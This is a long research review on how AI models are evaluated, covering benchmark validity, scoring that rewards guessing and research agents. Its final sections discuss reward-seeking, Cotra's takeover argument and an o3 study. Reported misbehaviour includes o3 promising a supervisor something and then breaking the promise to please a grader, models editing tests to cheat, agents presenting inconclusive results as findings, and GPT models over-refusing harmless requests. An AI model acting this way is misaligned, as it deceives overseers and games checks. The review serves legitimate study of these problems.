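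An employer who relies on a nurse's record also knows a good deal about how people generally behave. A nurse who is kind to patients on the ward is unlikely to become cruel because a form has a different layout. Models have failed in ways almost as strange, so a model's good conduct in one setting is weaker evidence of how it will behave in another. Lazar adds that laws, institutions and other people's reactions limit human inconsistency, and that AI systems may need something equivalent.

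Human agreement may still be the best check available when nobody can prove which moral answer is correct. Kilov and colleagues describe this as the usual reason for comparing models with people, and they accept that people generally judge clear cases competently. A model that rated abandoning a hit-and-run victim as acceptable would rightly fail such a comparison.

Agreement is a poorer guide to moral competence where thoughtful people differ. Suppose 60% of ethicists favour one verdict on a case and 40% the other. A model that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a randomly chosen ethicist 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen ethicists will agree with each other only 52% of the time. The model scores higher by following the majority, which requires no moral judgement.

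Snoswell and colleagues point out that combining many people's judgements can even produce a contradiction. Suppose three people consider whether Anna must repay some money, and all accept that she must repay it only if she promised to and the promise was binding.

| | Anna promised | The promise was binding | Anna must repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
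| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority says that Anna made a binding promise and that she doesn't have to keep it. A model can't match the majority on all three questions without contradicting itself.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should support them with adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. Unlike a test of agreement, this doesn't penalise a model for taking a defensible minority view, but it still relies on human judgement because people have to decide what range is acceptable.

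### Telling competence from imitation

Researchers could test a model's stated reasons by changing the facts behind them. If the chatbot says it won't help the patient exaggerate because others would have to wait longer, researchers could add that the earlier appointment will otherwise go unused. A model that was acting on its stated reason should then change its answer or give a different reason, such as honesty towards the doctor. If it repeats that others would wait longer, that reason probably had little to do with its answer.

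Lazar and two colleagues used a similar contrast to study refusals. They asked models for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm nobody, and added control cases where a model should refuse. According to Lazar, OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while xAI's Grok often helped in both. Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. The GPT models would have scored very well on a test with only the control cases, even though their refusal rate barely depended on whether the rule deserved obedience.

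A competent model's judgements should also be consistent. If it ranks saving ten people above saving five, it should choose saving ten over some third option, such as preserving a famous painting, at least as often as it chooses saving five. Lazar's group tested this with 100 sets of seven statements, each set running from a smaller to a larger amount of something valuable. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. But when each statement was compared with unrelated ones, the best models scored only 70 to 80% for consistency, and a base model scored 10%. The choices were artificial, so the scores don't predict what a model would do in practice, but they suggest that a model can put statements in the expected order without applying that order consistently in other comparisons.

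Moral competence also includes recognising when a case lacks a fact that would settle it. For example, a chatbot that asked the patient how bad the pain really was might find that no exaggeration was needed. Only three of the 69 papers in Snoswell's survey tested this ability.

Passing such tests is weaker evidence of moral competence once developers have trained models on them. Snoswell and colleagues hope to train a model on good examples of moral reasoning, use it to check other models' reasoning, and reward those models for scoring well. This might improve the models' judgement, but it would also make the checker's score a target, so researchers would need fresh cases to see if the improvement was real.

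The most direct evidence of moral competence would come from what a model does while working on something else. Lazar suggests taking records of real work by AI agents in which something morally important happened, having people identify it, and checking whether a model would notice it from the records alone. That would test whether the model recognizes moral issues under realistic conditions. To test whether it acts on them, researchers would also have to give it a task that becomes harder to finish if it acts on what it notices.

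## What does a benchmark score show about competence?

Arithmetic and programming problems have correct answers, so a test of them should be easier to trust than a test of morality. A model that gets 90% on a reasoning test has done well on those questions. But people who quote the score usually mean that the model can reason and will do about as well on problems outside the test, and they need more evidence than the score to support that.

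### From BIG-bench to BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Srivastava and colleagues published BIG-bench in 2022 to measure what language models could do and predict what larger ones would be able to do. They wanted tasks that seemed beyond the models of the time. As Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, on subjects from physics to social bias. Human experts checked and attempted the tasks, which gave researchers a human score to compare with each model's.

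Contributors also set a low score for each task, usually what guessing would earn, and a high score that counted as very good. BIG-bench then converted raw results to a common scale:

100 × (raw − low) / (high − low).

On a yes-or-no task with a low score of 50% and a high score of 100%, a raw score of 60% becomes 20. This makes sense because a model that could reliably answer a fifth of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would get 60% on average.

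The models of 2022 did poorly overall, but they beat the average human score on many tasks. Later that year, Suzgun and colleagues collected 23 tasks on which no model had yet beaten that score and called them BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they also dropped tasks with fewer than 103 examples and kept only those that were multiple-choice or required an exact match to the answer key. This made BBH easy to mark but excluded open-ended work.

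*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) explains that by early 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and developers had stopped reporting it. Parts of the test were easier than they looked. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and others had shortcuts. In one task, a model had to name the shape drawn by a piece of code, and the answer was "triangle" whenever the code had three line commands.

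To make BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), Kazemi's group, mostly at Google, replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones that draw on similar skills. They revised each task until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. For example, they first lengthened a set of logic puzzles made of "true" and "false", but one model solved them with a line of Python. They then replaced some instances of "true" with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Low scores on BBEH therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions.

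The best general-purpose model on BBEH, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8%. These scores are harmonic means, which give great weight to a model's worst tasks. DeepSeek R1 had a higher ordinary average over the 23 tasks than Gemini, 35% to 24%, but its harmonic mean was only 6.8% because it got nothing right on two of them. The harmonic mean suits somebody who needs a model with no serious weaknesses, but a company with one job to do would learn more from a model's score on the task most like that job.

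Scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to current models. On ARC-AGI-2, another reasoning test, Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the test's maker, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates ability in each subject for models released since 2023. In mathematics, it puts GPT-4 from 2023 at −1.85 and Qwen3.5, an open model from early 2026, at 1.58.

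### An answer key that records approval

One BIG-bench task tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. Researchers at Anthropic wrote about 200 requests, each with two replies, and marked the reply they considered better. A model earns a point when it gives that reply the higher probability. The researchers tried to choose pairs for which nearly everyone would agree, after careful thought, on the better reply.

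A score of 95% on this task means the model sided with the researchers on 95% of the pairs. If people had written the task in 1980 and included the ulcer question, they would have marked the stress answer as better, and a model that chose the infection answer would have lost a point. The task also tests only whether a model can recognise a good reply, so a model could pick the harmless reply from every pair and still write harmful ones.

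For some abilities, a record of what people approve of is the right answer key. In one BBEH task, models read a description of a New Yorker cartoon and choose the funniest caption. It is hard to see what could make a caption funny other than people finding it funny.

### What construct validity requires

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for it. The table applies them to a test meant to measure school mathematics.

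| Kind of validity | What it requires of the test |
|---|---|
| Face | The questions look like school mathematics |
| Content | They cover geometry and fractions as well as addition |
| Ecological | They resemble problems that pupils and teachers really have |
| Predictive | Models with high scores do well on next year's exam papers |
| Convergent | Scores rise and fall with scores on other mathematics tests |
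| Discriminant | Scores follow results on history tests less closely |

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. Its makers said it was useful for probing "informal reasoning", and that its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logic. A low score could mean that a model misread the questions, or that it reasoned well but made arithmetic errors. The makers gave their own model a calculator to prevent such errors, but they did not build one into the test, so other developers' scores may not be comparable. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but would want a clearer argument before anyone treated it as a test of logical reasoning.

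Many benchmarks have less support than this. Bean and 29 expert reviewers reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Tests of alignment often had this problem, since people disagree about what counts as harmless. Only 53% of papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers who judged the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

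Benchmark quality had not obviously improved by October 2026, when the research group Epoch AI published reviews of more benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

### What would it mean for a model to "reason"?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a test of an ability such as reasoning valid. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. According to the causal account, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists inside the model and differences in it cause differences in scores. Researchers have traced a few narrow behaviours, such as addition, to parts of a network, but nothing as broad as reasoning. According to the inferential account, a test is valid if the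 evidence supports the conclusions people draw from its scores. Freiesleben objects that this account doesn't explain what reasoning is.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which defines an ability by its relations to other abilities. People who reason well, for example, also tend to have good working memory and to do well at logic puzzles, number sequences and planning. Researchers should describe this network of abilities first and then write tests for each part, because a test of number sequences alone leaves out most of what people mean by reasoning.

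The best-supported network comes from studies of people, and models may not share it. In 2025 DeepSeek-V3, then among the best open models, answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". We wouldn't expect this mistake from a person who could write a working program. Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may differ, but wants researchers to start from the human one because readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense.

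### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Kearns tried to find such a structure in BBH results. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which treats each test score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error:

x = Lf + e.

Here x lists a model's scores on all the tasks, f lists its hidden abilities, L lists the weights for how strongly each ability affects each score, and e lists the errors. A computer finds the weights that best explain which scores rise and fall together across many models.

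Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64, and the standard method produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted a factor like this as general ability. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size, because models with more parameters do better at almost everything. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

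In Kearns's version, model size influences the hidden abilities, and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from random guessing. This produced three main factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links the largest to simple counting and parsing, the next to reasoning and common sense, and the smallest to tasks that require keeping track of many steps, which only the biggest models did well on.

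The evidence for these three abilities is still weak. Kearns argues that including size broke up the dominant factor, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have made most of the difference. When Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted its scores, the new method beat the main alternative on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). All the tasks were multiple choice, so some of the remaining correlation may come from the shared format rather than shared abilities.

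### Leaked questions and narrow samples

A developer has to make some assumptions to generalise from a score to new questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists three that are sufficient: the test questions are independent of the model, they are a random sample of the questions the developer cares about, and there are enough of them.

Leaked questions break the assumption of independence. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, but 30% of a test's questions were in its training data and it remembers the answers. It will score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%. Developers can cause a milder form of this problem without a leak. If they try many training methods and keep those that raise the score on a popular test, they will gradually adapt their models to that test. To guard against leaks, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and putting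 a unique string of characters in every file, so that developers can find the test in their training data and remove it. BIG-bench included such a string from the start.

Questions chosen for convenience may differ from the questions that matter. About 27% of the benchmarks in Bean's review used data chosen at least partly because it was easy to get. For example, some take problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

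Small samples make scores imprecise. BBEH has 200 questions for most tasks, so a model that scores 50% on one of them might score from about 43% to 57% on a much larger set. Mistakes in the answer key also limit what a score shows. Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research* that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, a standard test of image recognition, are wrong or ambiguous. If 6% of a key is wrong, a perfect model will score 94%. A model that scores 99% must have reproduced most of the mistakes, which suggests that it has seen the key.

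### Scoring that rewards guessing

When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks encourage such guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when uncertain.

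They propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the size of the penalty stated in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being correct then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose two models both know 60 answers out of 100 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. The guesser gets 10 more right and 30 wrong.

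| Required confidence t | Penalty | Model that guesses | Model that says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including BBH. Nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit. The researchers don't think separate tests for invented facts will solve the problem, because developers will still compete on the main benchmarks, where guessing can raise their models' scores.

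This argument shows an incentive to guess, but not how many invented facts that incentive explains. Kalai's group also proves that models would make such errors before anyone tested them. If 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Right-or-wrong scoring helps explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

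Developers can also change the reward in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state a confidence, q, with each answer. The reward was c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 25% chance of being right averages −0.5 if it claims to be certain and 0.06 if it says 25%, so it does best by stating its confidence honestly. Training on this reward improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results. The reward still favors a guess slightly over no answer, but the stated confidence lets the user see that the answer is a guess.

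### The same model in a different setup

A score measures a model together with the prompt, tools and marking program that the testers used. In the original BBH paper, Suzgun and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model, beat the average human score on 17 of the 23 tasks when the prompt led it to write out its reasoning before answering. They had chosen the 23 tasks because no model had beaten that score when asked for the answer directly.

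The test setup still has a large effect on scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup in November 2026, and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example of such a change with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from what it could see. When testers let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

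Which score to use depends on the question. A shared setup tests every model under the same conditions, though these may suit some models better than others. A setup adapted to each model shows what the model can do with suitable support, which is closer to what a customer gets from a finished product. A low score in any single setup is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

A benchmark score can also depend on the program that marks the answers. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reran BBEH on five open models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, got 20.3% and GPT-OSS, with 20 billion, got 19.1%. But the marking program could not find a final answer in 58.3% of GPT-OSS's responses, against 4.3% of Llama's. Where it found an answer, GPT-OSS was right about 46% of the time and Llama about 21%. This comparison may overstate GPT-OSS's ability, since it may have reached an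 answer mainly on the easier problems. Still, the similar scores hide a large difference in how the models failed, since Llama often gave a wrong answer and GPT-OSS often gave none that the program could find.

### Can high-scoring models do open-ended research?

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can mark. Researchers also have to decide what to try, what would count as evidence and when to give up. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly.

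*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave whole research questions to agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps alone. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, so the answers could not have leaked. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors graded the agent's papers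 as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the inconclusive results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

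Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an agent's work. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Anonymous peer review would avoid some of the bias, but it can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

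Other evidence supports this. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to speed up the training of a small language model, a goal whose progress a program can measure. The agents combined known techniques well, but none produced a fundamentally new method. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and finished five papers. AI reviewers found these good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had checked whether the AI reviewers' judgments matched human decisions.

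Models do better on ordinary office work, though still worse than their benchmark scores might suggest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of six models on 11 of Epoch AI's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to hand over his work to AI, it failed every task.

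### When rising scores went with real ability

In mathematics, higher scores came with the ability to solve new problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd wrote that he had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

Two months later, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported the results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and both proofs have versions a computer can check. A leaked answer can't explain these results, because nobody had solved the problem before.

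Success on open problems is still uneven. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz describes results that OpenAI released in October from a model that had attempted about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That is an extraordinary achievement for mathematics, but the model would probably fail on any single open problem someone brought to it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an earlier case from science, the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went partly to researchers whose program far surpassed previous ones on a benchmark for predicting the shapes of proteins. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls SWE-bench "a reliable proxy" for coding ability. SWE-bench tests models on fixing faults in real programs, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it. Clark's evidence is that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write all their code through AI. This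 evidence is anecdotal and comes from a company that sells such systems, but it concerns people's actual work.

These successes are compatible with the papers' rejection. A proof checker can test whether a model has succeeded, and so can a benchmark for proteins or code. No program could have detected that the datasets Kirgis's agents used were too small to settle the question. A high score on checkable problems is therefore good evidence about other checkable problems, but weaker evidence about work whose quality people have to judge. The gap between the two kinds of work may be closing, but it is hard to track. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

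### Competence can rise while approval falls

Lambert and Calandra argued in 2023 that developers were wrong to assume that a rising reward score meant a better model. They called the problem objective mismatch. Nothing in the mathematics of RLHF links the reward score to the benchmarks developers later use to test the policy. The reward can rise while the model gets worse at tasks that the raters' data didn't cover, as happened with the first version of InstructGPT. Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model, but it doesn't connect training to the benchmarks either.

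They argued this point without measuring it, and later results have partly supported it. Frick's experiment with nine reward models suggested that the two kinds of score often rise together. Developers have also tied training more closely to benchmarks by rewarding answers that a program can check.

Such training helps more with some tasks than others. On BBEH, for example, the difference between GPT-4o, a general chat model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, varies considerably from task to task.

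| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 90% |
| Sorting words in an altered alphabet | 22% | 77.5% |
| Judging causes | 54% | 54% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5% | 24% |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23% | 16% |

The models differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. But o3-mini gained most where a program could check the answer, and did worse where the right answer depended on how people would interpret a remark. Kazemi and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole test.

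### Do safety benchmarks measure alignment?

A test presented as a measure of alignment can mostly measure competence. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. On a truthfulness test, for example, a model has to know a fact to state it correctly, so a larger model will usually score higher even if it is no more honest than a smaller one. A developer could then present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

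One remedy is to compare each model with others of similar ability. Suppose that, across many models, the average safety score is 20 + 0.8 × capability. This predicts a safety score of 60 for a model with a capability score of 50, and 92 for one with a capability score of 90. If the weaker model gets 70 and the stronger one 85, the stronger model has the higher safety score, but only the weaker one is safer than its ability would predict. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety method works should use this comparison. Somebody choosing a model may still care more about the raw score, since a model that makes fewer false statements is more useful whatever the reason.

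A benchmark's correlation with general capability can also change over time. Sycophancy, for example, once seemed to increase with capability and now seems to decrease. If that continues, a falling sycophancy score will increasingly reflect general progress, and researchers will have to recalculate the score that capability alone predicts for each generation of models.

The models in the guessing example can answer the same 60 questions without guessing, so they are equally competent. They differ only in whether they say so when they don't have an answer. A test that penalizes wrong answers would detect that difference, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong scoring would rank the less honest model first.

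## Does a model trained on a proxy come to pursue the proxy?

Training rewards what a model does, and several different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program whose developers wanted it to collect a coin and rewarded it for exactly that. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

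Suppose developers fixed every measurement problem in the ulcer case, so that the grader (whatever scores the model's answers) always gives full marks for naming the infection and recommending a test. A chatbot that gives this answer every time may be trying to help the patient, working out what the grader will reward, or mentioning *Helicobacter pylori* out of habit whenever the word "ulcer" appears. It would get the same marks in each case but behave differently in other situations.

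| Situation | Trying to help | Trying to please the grader | Following a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a stomach ulcer, as in training | Names the infection | Names the infection | Names the infection |
| A question about a mouth ulcer | Gives the causes of mouth ulcers | Gives whatever it expects to score well | Names the stomach infection |
| The chatbot learns that the grader now prefers the stress answer | Names the infection | Blames stress | Names the infection |
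| The chatbot is sure that nobody is grading | Names the infection | Hard to predict | Names the infection |

A model could therefore be misaligned despite a perfect reward signal, or aligned despite a flawed one. For example, a chatbot whose raters sometimes preferred the stress answer might still learn to care about patients' health.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may do this when it writes programs but not when it chats. The definition covers a model that pursues approval, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

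Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A model may reward hack from a learned habit, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without any idea that a grader exists. A reward-seeking model, however, may behave impeccably as long as it thinks good behaviour scores well.

### Turner and Cotra on what reward does

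In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people wrongly assume a trained system pursues reward. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example that goes back to Turner, in which a robot learns to grab trash whenever its vision system detects some near the centre of its view. Reward isn't part of this rule, even though it may have produced it.

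Turner supported the argument by pointing out that people can refuse a drug they know would be intensely rewarding, because they don't want to become someone who craves it. This refusal would be hard to explain if reward automatically became the goal of anything that learns from it. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but such proofs require the learner to try every action, and a person who refuses the drug never tries it. Critics reply that human brains do much more than learn from reward, so our ability to refuse a drug may be weak evidence about models.

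Ajeya Cotra reached a more worrying conclusion the same year, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagined a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across a wide range of tasks, until the model understands people well and knows how its developers are training it. The company's raters make some predictable mistakes. When they mistakenly prefer a false answer, an honest model loses reward, while a model that works out what they will reward gives them the false answer and keeps the reward. Cotra called this second strategy playing the training game. Each such mistake therefore pushes training a little further towards models that play the game.

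The size of this push depends on how often raters err. Suppose that training weights whole strategies by exp(k × average reward), as the best policy under a KL penalty weights answers. Suppose also that raters wrongly penalise honesty on 5% of questions, so the honest strategy averages 0.95 and playing the game averages 1. If the model plays the game in one attempt in 1,000 at first, it will do so in about 13% of attempts at a k of 100. If raters err on only 1% of questions, the share is about 0.3%. If they make no mistakes, it stays at one in 1,000, because both strategies get the same reward and training cannot remove either.

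Turner and Cotra disagree less than their titles suggest. Turner denied that reward automatically becomes a goal, which leaves open that it sometimes does. Cotra's argument depends on the model being able to think about its grader. The boat-racing program had no concept of a grader, but language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models. Experiments are needed to find out whether thoughts about the grader occur during training, earn reward and become more common.

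Aims other than reward-seeking could survive training equally well. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that fit training almost perfectly, and there is little reason to expect it more than the others. *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

The most direct experiment so far is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper by Højmark's group, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The group used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training.

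A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, so reading its written reasoning is not a reliable way to find reward-seeking. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well either, because the model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. In one case, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, written as though the belief were true. The documents described what somebody preferred but never showed a model acting on that preference, so that the model could not copy the behaviour.

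One belief concerned two ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a compact one-line form called a comprehension and a longer loop. If a model reads that graders reward comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of the model that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, and taught a second copy the reverse. They then calculated

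grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

The researchers repeated this with two other matters of style, quotation marks and error handling. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation, which served as a control. They also set those three against each other. They trained 36 separate copies of each of the four versions of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

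Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions of the model, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

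### When honesty depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty because honesty matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then turned out to need it to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
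|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions. It broke its promise when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted it kept, and kept it when it believed that leadership cared more about finishing the task. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The late version already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so it didn't learn to do this from them. The belief that the grader valued honesty lowered the rate. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both made the model more likely to think about honesty at all.

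In one transcript, the late version wrote that leadership treated any deception as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if the model kept its word, so it should make the promise and break it. In a separate test, it was supposed to give a random odd number, but stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how common such reasoning is. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and aimed 39 to 42% of their final actions at it.

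### How far to trust the measurement

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing copy leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this copy had learned its role less thoroughly than the others, and the original model had already favoured the grader.

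They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

The o3 result comes from a single training run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks. Differences between the documents could favour one party, so the size of any single gap is uncertain, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew between versions that were given the same documents. Later versions might also have been better at recalling the documents, but the researchers examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the increase.

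In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on OLMo 3, before and after its training on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is ambiguous, because the documents may have failed to change its behaviour for reasons other than a lack of reward-seeking. They had revised their own documents and training method many times before the measurement worked reliably. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

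Evidence from other models mostly concerns awareness of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This result is closer to evidence of reward-seeking because it shows that the representation affected behaviour.

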